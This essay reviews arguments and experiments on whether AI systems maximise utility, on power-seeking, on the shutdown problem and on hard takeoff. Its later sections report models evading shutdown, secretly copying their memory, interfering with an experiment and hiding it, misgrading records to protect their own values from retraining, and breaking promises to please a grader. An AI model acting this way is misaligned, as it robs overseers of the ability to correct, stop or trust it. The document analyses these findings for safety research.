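She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still fail the test that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let nothing have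 a utility of 0. The preference for the certain million requires:

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), and so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

The other preference requires 0.10 × u(5) to be greater than 0.11 × u(1), so no utility function fits both preferences. The pressure may be stronger on software, which developers can retrain in weeks, but it may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

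### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax in the United States, or an asteroid disaster. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They normally asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

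They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Since models sometimes give different answers to the same question, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

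Larger models were more coherent on nearly every measure. They gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one in the pizza example. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. When an option was a lottery, its utility in larger models was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires.

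Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some things as a means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation, such as working hard, affects the chance of a good outcome, such as a promotion. As models got larger, the value they placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value they placed on its likely outcomes. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

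These results are evidence against the common view that language models only repeat scattered opinions, but they are weaker evidence that the models maximise anything. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility fitted from its forced choices. The largest models did so a little over 60 per cent of the time. The choices had no consequences for the models, and nobody tested whether the models would accept a series of trades that predictably lost them money.

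The experiment doesn't settle Thornley's question about completeness either. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. When GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference, partly because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better, but a model with a preferential gap could behave the same way.

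A good fit can't rule out such gaps. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and A− a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.1, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 25. According to the formula, the model will choose A over A− about 99 per cent of the time, A over B 54 per cent of the time and A− over B 46 per cent of the time. This matches the pattern of Thornley's egg and album almost exactly. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choice changes.

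The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar when the question was in any of seven languages, contained typing errors, labelled the options differently or came after long stretches of unrelated computer code. But utilities changed a great deal when the researchers told a model to answer as a particular politician. Those of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. A single network can therefore produce several coherent sets of preferences, depending on its instructions, whereas Omohundro had expected a system to have a single utility function and protect it.

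The evidence about the drives that should follow from maximising utility was mixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Omohundro would have predicted. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without force, but larger models didn't favour them more. Most larger models strongly opposed outcomes that would give an AI power by force. Developers train these models to sound harmless, so the models' answers may not show what they would do.

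The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes comes from the losses that incoherent agents suffer. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If the models learned a consistent ranking from human writing, their coherence would be real, but it would not be evidence that such losses make agents coherent.

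### Do models fail in a consistent way?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. If a very capable AI does something its developers didn't intend, it might be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be acting in a confused way that serves no goal. To tell these apart, they ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

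error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about the model's attitude to matters such as its own survival. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

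The clearest finding was that errors were more incoherent when the reasoning was longer, across all the tasks and models. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the paper also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects on coherence. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less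 coherent.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this measure has little to do with the coherence that matters for AI risk. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence of almost exactly 1, although it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

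The software task shows how much the measure can depend on ability. Researchers score a repair by running tests on it, and Hägele and colleagues count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model passes a particular test in a proportion p of its attempts, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so for that test:

incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

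When a model's pass rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent, its incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but this increase is not evidence about its goals. The same arithmetic can't easily explain the finding about long reasoning, because models tend to pass less often on harder tasks, which would lower their incoherence. That finding is therefore more convincing than the one about size.

Even a sound measure of consistent errors would not measure consistent goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night has mixed success but the same goal throughout. A model may also have a consistent bias because it lacks an ability. The smaller networks in the imitation task missed the target because they couldn't follow the algorithm, not because they were misaligned.

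The LessWrong post also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis, since by its author's count, models in most of the experiments became more coherent with size or stayed the same. The researchers had also argued that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same mathematical type. The post quotes an answer from the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that this is equally true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers don't choose systems at random, and they work hard to make models that can finish long tasks.

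In a reply under the post, the researchers agreed with some of the criticism. They wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for their measure. They also accepted that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They add that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

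The revised abstract still predicts that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The experiments don't support a prediction that broad, but they give some reason to expect unreliable behaviour on long tasks, which the picture of a perfect maximiser leaves out.

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues found mixed results. These findings are compatible because the first study measured whether a model's preferences fit together and the second measured whether its errors repeat. A commenter on the LessWrong post described a third meaning of coherence, which is how well the parts of a system work together compared with how well they could. Google is probably less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. An AI could also be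 incoherent in this sense and still be dangerous.

### Which versions of the claim survive

| Version of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility | Refuted by Thornley's rule, for agents that know which offers are coming and can refuse them |
| Any AI behaves as if it maximises some utility function | True but empty, if the function can be about whole histories |
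| The language models of 2024 consistently choose what their own fitted utilities rank highest | Refuted by their answers to open questions |
| Larger models have more coherent preferences | Supported for forced choices between descriptions, open for actions |
| Training and competition will push advanced AI towards pursuing goals in the world | Open |

The last version matters most for safety. It is a prediction about what developers will build, which is much weaker than Omohundro's claim that any agent must behave this way. Omohundro expected something like the decline in circular preferences long before anyone could test it, which is the kind of result Lakatos wanted from a progressive programme.

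Supporters of the argument could now make riskier predictions, such as that more capable agents will turn down money pumps that use up real resources, and will keep the same priorities when told to play a different character. If AI systems instead learn to work alone for weeks while their priorities still depend on whom they are told to imitate, it would be hard to argue that greater ability leads to a single, protected utility function.

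## What research the utility-maximiser idea led to, and what it led researchers to overlook

From about 2007, without knowing whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility, alignment researchers worked out what such an agent would do and how people could keep control of it. Four lines of this work became central to the field: the argument that gaining power helps achieve most goals, the problem of building an agent that accepts shutdown, a model of an agent that defers to people, and the study of goals that a system learns in training. Some of this work survived the failure of the original idea much better than the rest.

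### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't win games while it is off, and Bostrom extended the reasoning to many goals and many kinds of resource. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower everyone permanently.

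The informal argument applies to systems that pursue goals over time, even if they aren't exact expected-utility maximisers, because any agent that plans ahead can notice that it will need to be running later to carry out its plans. The argument may apply weakly to systems with many competing goals.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. Their agent moves between states, each of which gives it a reward. The power of a state is roughly the best average reward the agent could get from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For example, an agent might be able to enter either a shutdown state that it can never leave or a room of three states where it can move freely or stay put. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and each state in the room has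 a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so by the same counting, a patient agent does best by entering the room in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result, in which "most" reward functions means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

These theorems do need the idea, because they describe agents that choose optimally for a reward function. They also count possible reward functions, not the systems developers are likely to build. Thorstad shows the difficulty by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, where the agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine connected states out of a total of twelve, the best state is in Dreamland three times out of four, so most agents should go there and stay. A defender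 can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep. That is surely true, but it means the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want. The proofs are still valid, but they are much less useful as forecasts.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the result closer to trained systems. They assumed that training settles what an agent values in the situations it has met, and that all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, a patient agent avoids shutdown. The more such states there are, the more functions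 lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and the less likely shutdown becomes.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that they are all equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and now meets an unattended albino snake. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, we can't use its training to predict whether it will steal this one. But neural networks do generalise to similar cases, though not perfectly. The swapping argument is a good reason to test how a model handles shutdown requests in unfamiliar situations, but we can't use it to estimate how often the model will refuse them.

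### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to build a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that accepts correction. It should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

A utility maximiser has trouble with even the simplest part of this, which is leaving its shutdown button alone. If it values carrying on at 9 and shutdown at 5, it will give up anything worth less than 4 to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it will press the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if the two values are exactly equal, and almost any change in its circumstances will make them unequal again.

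Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, proposed a correction to the utility function that would keep the two values equal whatever happened. An agent with this correction has no reason to guard the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. None of the proposals in the 2015 paper met all the requirements.

Anyone who runs a powerful machine wants to be able to shut it down, whether or not they think of it as a maximiser. But the difficulty of doing so depends on the maximiser idea, because it arises from the agent comparing shutdown with everything else on a single scale.

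### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017, with an agent that is unsure what people want. In their off-switch game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether it may act. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows which case it is, and so allows the good action and stops the bad one. The expected values are:

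acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent therefore does better for the person by letting them control the off switch. Whatever the numbers, deferring to someone who knows the answer is never worse on average than acting or switching off, because that person always picks the better option.

Yudkowsky and others have objected that this reason to defer vanishes once the agent has learned all it can. The agent learns what people want by watching and asking them, which reduces its uncertainty. The table gives the expected values as the agent becomes surer that the action is good. The last column assumes a person who makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time.

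| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who is always right | Deferring to a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In this example the agent gains from deferring only while its own chance of being wrong is higher than the person's. A confident agent will ignore the switch, which does no harm if its confidence is justified. But if its designers gave it a mistaken model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, it can learn all it can and still be confidently wrong, which is when people would most need the switch.

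The guarantee holds only if the agent is a utility maximiser, because the agent defers only as a result of calculating expected utility. The more general lesson, that being unsure what someone wants is a reason to ask them, also applies to other agents. A new employee who isn't sure what a client wants has reason to ask before sending a contract, and developers can train a language model to ask without giving it a utility function.

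### Goals that a system learns in training

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the maximiser idea to the trained network itself. Developers use training to search for a network that scores well, and that network may itself search for actions that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser and separated two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one: whether the training objective captures what developers want, and whether the trained network pursues that objective or a different one that happened to produce good scores. In the worst case, a network with a different goal understands that it is in training and behaves well so that developers won't change it.

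The definition of a mesa-optimiser in "Risks from Learned Optimization" requires an objective represented inside the network, but later experimenters could see what had gone wrong with an agent from its behaviour, without finding a utility function or a search procedure inside it. They trained the agent to open chests with keys, then put it somewhere with plenty of keys, where it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

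Researchers who did not use the utility-maximiser idea had also noticed that networks can learn something other than what their designers intended. In 2018 researchers reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Hubinger and colleagues therefore deserve less credit for identifying the general problem than for considering a system that knows about its own training. That idea came directly from thinking of the network as an agent with a goal to protect.

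### What models did in 2026

By 2026 researchers could compare these arguments with the behaviour of capable models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces for serious misbehaviour. In one simulation, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment on another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered, but almost always told the team.

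Another experiment bears more directly on Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals. The researchers asked models to grade records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, so the correct grade was always that it had not complied. When Claude Opus 4.8 read that developers would use the correct grade to train future models out of such refusals, it gave the wrong grade 74 per cent of the time. When it read instead that the wrong grade would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong grade 3 per cent of the time.

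This looks a lot like an agent guarding its values against change, but instrumental convergence is a claim about why such behaviour happens. If it is right, agents with very different final goals should all behave this way. The models in these experiments mostly acted against particular harms they objected to, as a conscientious human employee might, and they had learned from a great deal of human writing. In one clearer case of self-preservation, a model instructed to accept shutdown gracefully secretly copied its memory. A better test would be to give models a range of goals with no moral content and see whether the same interference appears.

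Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates don't measure how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Some models may have recognised that they were being tested.

The evidence on shutdown is mixed too. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that a team at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down.

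*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests in which the agent can check whether the request is authentic. Some agents said they carried on because they put the task first. The chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason, so the informal argument seems to have described something real. But a robot that cared only about winning would have no reason to comply just because the request was worded more clearly. Most of these models seem to have been weighing one instruction against another.

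*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that seeks high scores is hard to tell from one that tries to do what its developers intend, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If a model seeks high scores, its two copies should behave differently.

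They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its work only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
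|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later versions also sided more with the grader in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. The increase was clear in some of those tests and uncertain in others.

This is good evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' concern that training can produce a system that behaves as intended for the wrong reason, but much weaker evidence for a utility maximiser. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Omohundro expected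 a system to apply a single goal everywhere, and the experiment's results can be explained without such a goal.

### The assumption that made shutdown look nearly impossible

Soares and colleagues had trouble with shutdown partly because they assumed that an agent's preferences are complete, with no preferential gaps. Thornley, commenting as EJT, says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, thought coherence arguments forced them to assume this. The dispute over those arguments showed that an agent can have such gaps without falling for money pumps.

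With such a gap, the values of carrying on and shutting down don't have to be kept exactly equal. If the gap between a short run and a long one is large enough, the agent still has no preference between them after the long run improves.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to train agents with a very large gap of this kind. He calls everything an agent does up to its shutdown a trajectory. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

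One training question for language models offers a choice between shutdown after 50,000 steps, with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, and shutdown after 100,000 steps, with an analysis that scores 9 or 7. The agent should always choose the higher score when two runs are the same length, but should choose randomly between the short run that scores 5 and the long run that scores 9.

In practice an agent can rarely choose its length outright, but it may be able to change the odds. Another question gives it a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with work that scores 9. It can spend some time on a script that changes the odds to 25 and 75 per cent, but the lost time lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected scores are:

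leaving the odds alone: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10

changing the odds: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script to change the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The script lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late. Because the agent has no preference between early and late shutdown that could make up for this loss, it does not write the script.

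Thornley proves that his condition, together with some others that competent agents plausibly meet, leads to this behaviour in general. He calls the behaviour neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between runs of different lengths. Roughly, it acts as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect your chance of dying at any moment. It would not give anything up to hide from its operators or disable a shutdown button so that it could run longer.

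This should hold even if the agent wants something bad, such as making as many paperclips as possible, so Thornley offers it as an extra safeguard in case developers fail to give the agent good goals. He also expects it to be easier to train than a direct rule against resisting shutdown, because the length of a run is easy to measure, while whether an action counts as manipulating the operators depends on complicated human preferences.

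### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training tends to teach an agent to pick the same best option every time. Thornley's method gives the agent a lower reward for repeating a run length, and doesn't let it remember its earlier choices. It also divides the score by the best possible score for the chosen length, so a long run earns no more than an equally well-executed short one.

A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent does its work perfectly in two runs. It earns 1 for each run, but only 0.9 for the second if it chooses the same length as in the first. If it always chooses the longer run, it earns 1.9 in total. It would earn 2 by alternating, but it can't remember what it chose last time. If it tosses a fair coin, it chooses different lengths half the time and earns 1.95 on average, and no other rule available to it does better.

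Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks on similar grids and to language models. They measured how randomly an agent chooses between lengths with the formula:

neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the agent picks each length. With two lengths, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0, a 75–25 split scores 0.81 and an even split scores 1. They measured usefulness as the share of the best possible score for whichever length the agent chose.

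On new grids, agents with the new training scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for agents with ordinary training. They were also 11 or 17 per cent more useful, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suspect that random choices kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier language-model results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and random ordering. The paper now reports neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for four models, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. The models lost almost no usefulness.

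The harder test used questions like the one about the script, where the model can pay to change the odds of shutdown. None of the training questions had this form. In a second version of the test, the gain from paying was small.

| Model | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary training | Paid, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
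| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models improved, but on the main test each still paid to delay shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more, whereas a perfectly neutral agent would never pay. So far, training on simple choices between lengths has produced only a little of the behaviour that matters for safety.

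More erratic behaviour after training can't fully explain the results. It would pull every figure towards 50 per cent, but Qwen3-14B fell below 50 per cent on the small-gain test. The models also still took actions that improved their scores when doing so had no downside, and they almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward.

### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that the neutrality that makes agents safer also makes them perform worse. Suppose an agent on a grid can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time, averaging 50.5 coins, and would do the same if the long run were worth a million. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because that score is based only on how well the agent did for the run length it chose.

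Cullen and colleagues knew this when they chose the measure. An agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, because real work seldom offers a clear choice between a shorter and a longer run, and an agent will usually do best by doing the task. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. The objection remains serious for tasks where an agent has a good reason to ask for more time.

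Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley thinks. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but a well-trained dog drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. From a request, the agent learns that a person thinks something is wrong, and if it cares at all about people's wishes, it may then prefer to shut down. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning. Thornley's proposal is for agents that don't care enough about those wishes, so the two disagree mainly about how likely developers are to build such agents, which they can't settle with a theorem about preferences.

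A reader of the LessWrong version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggested that a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. According to the reply, the structure of the agent's preferences doesn't rule this out, but exact copies would also be neutral, and the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing. Neutrality also meets only some of the requirements Soares and colleagues set. It doesn't make an agent honest or give it a reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

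Researchers lost little by coming to the proposal late unless it works on more capable agents, in which case they lost a lot. Robert Aumann had published on incomplete preferences in 1962, so Soares and colleagues could have used the mathematics in 2015. Thornley applied it to their problem nearly a decade later. He attributes the delay to a belief that capable agents could not have such preferences. That fits the history, but very few people were working on the problem in those years, and they may not have got round to it.

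The maximiser idea also helped Thornley find a solution. Because Soares and colleagues had stated the problem in terms of preferences and utilities, he could check which of their assumptions caused it and drop only that one. Wimsatt thinks false models are useful when their errors can be traced in this way. The agent Thornley proposes still maximises expected utility, except that it ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

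## Hard takeoff, claim by claim

The sudden takeoff is harder to break into separate claims than the shutdown problem, because Yudkowsky never wrote it out as a list of premises. It contains at least five claims. AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within hours to weeks. This would happen inside one small project. Insight into how to design a mind would matter more than computing power. People outside the project would have little warning. Finally, a feedback loop in AI research would drive the takeoff. The evidence since 2008 supports the last claim much better than the other four.

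### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the growth would happen. He pictured AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improving together, with no project able to do it alone, while Yudkowsky thought one AI could leave the rest of the world behind. Much of their argument was therefore about whether an improvement in one place would spread to others.

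*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, scores the predictions that already had strong evidence for or against them. For each one, the reviewer asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, lead to AI? | No | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
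| Which comes first, AI or uploaded brains? | AI | Uploads, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help the others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | A great deal | Unclear |
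| How many big insights are missing? | Between one and about ten | Few big ones, many small ones | Probably Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, on a small sample. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw that no two projects at AI conferences had compatible designs, and inferred that one AI's improvements would not carry over to others. Hanson thought new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did. Researchers have since settled largely on one type of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text.

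Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power behind machine-learning projects doubled every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. The reviewer thinks this growth was nearly always essential to the progress. Yudkowsky later attributed the need for so much computing power to the researchers' limitations, not to any basic fact about computer science. His claim failed as a forecast of how people would build capable AI, though he may be right that a much better designer could manage with a desktop. The claim about a small project also failed, because small projects can't afford the machines.

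Readers of the review disputed several of its verdicts. One remarked that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may never have been much of a prediction. People still argue this way about the question of human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

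The reviewer also left out every prediction that nobody could yet check, including the one about the feedback loop. Hanson's better score is a good reason to trust his method of relying on economic patterns that had already predicted other things correctly, but it isn't evidence that AI cannot speed up AI research.

### Fast change without a jump

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued instead that before anybody builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, people will already be using one that is fairly good at it. Progress would then speed up over years instead of days. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent or so, so even his slow takeoff would be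 the fastest economic change in history.

Yudkowsky argued from biology that ability can increase suddenly. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built rockets, so he thought most of the difference must lie in the design. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies do select for useful abilities at every step, he argued, so they are less likely to miss a huge improvement that a small change would bring.

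Christiano's account fits the years since 2018 far better. Companies sold language models, and used them in their own research, long before the models could do everything a researcher does. AI also did not reach human level on any particular day. In late 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same month, outside investigators reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training new models. Yudkowsky's estimate of hours to weeks counts from the point when an AI can carry out that research by itself. No AI can do that yet, so his estimate is untested.

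Christiano's economic test could fail too. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless developers slow down. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, it will precede the economic change Christiano expected to come first, as Yudkowsky thought it might.

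### When does a feedback loop speed up?

Economists have a simple way to express Yudkowsky's point that progress would be steady only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of computers stayed the same. The AI would keep finding better software, which would then do more research. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

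The outcome depends on a number they call r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort that has gone into it. Suppose r is 1.2. To double the software again, the AI needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the previous doubling took. However, the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long. In general:

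time for a doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
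| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

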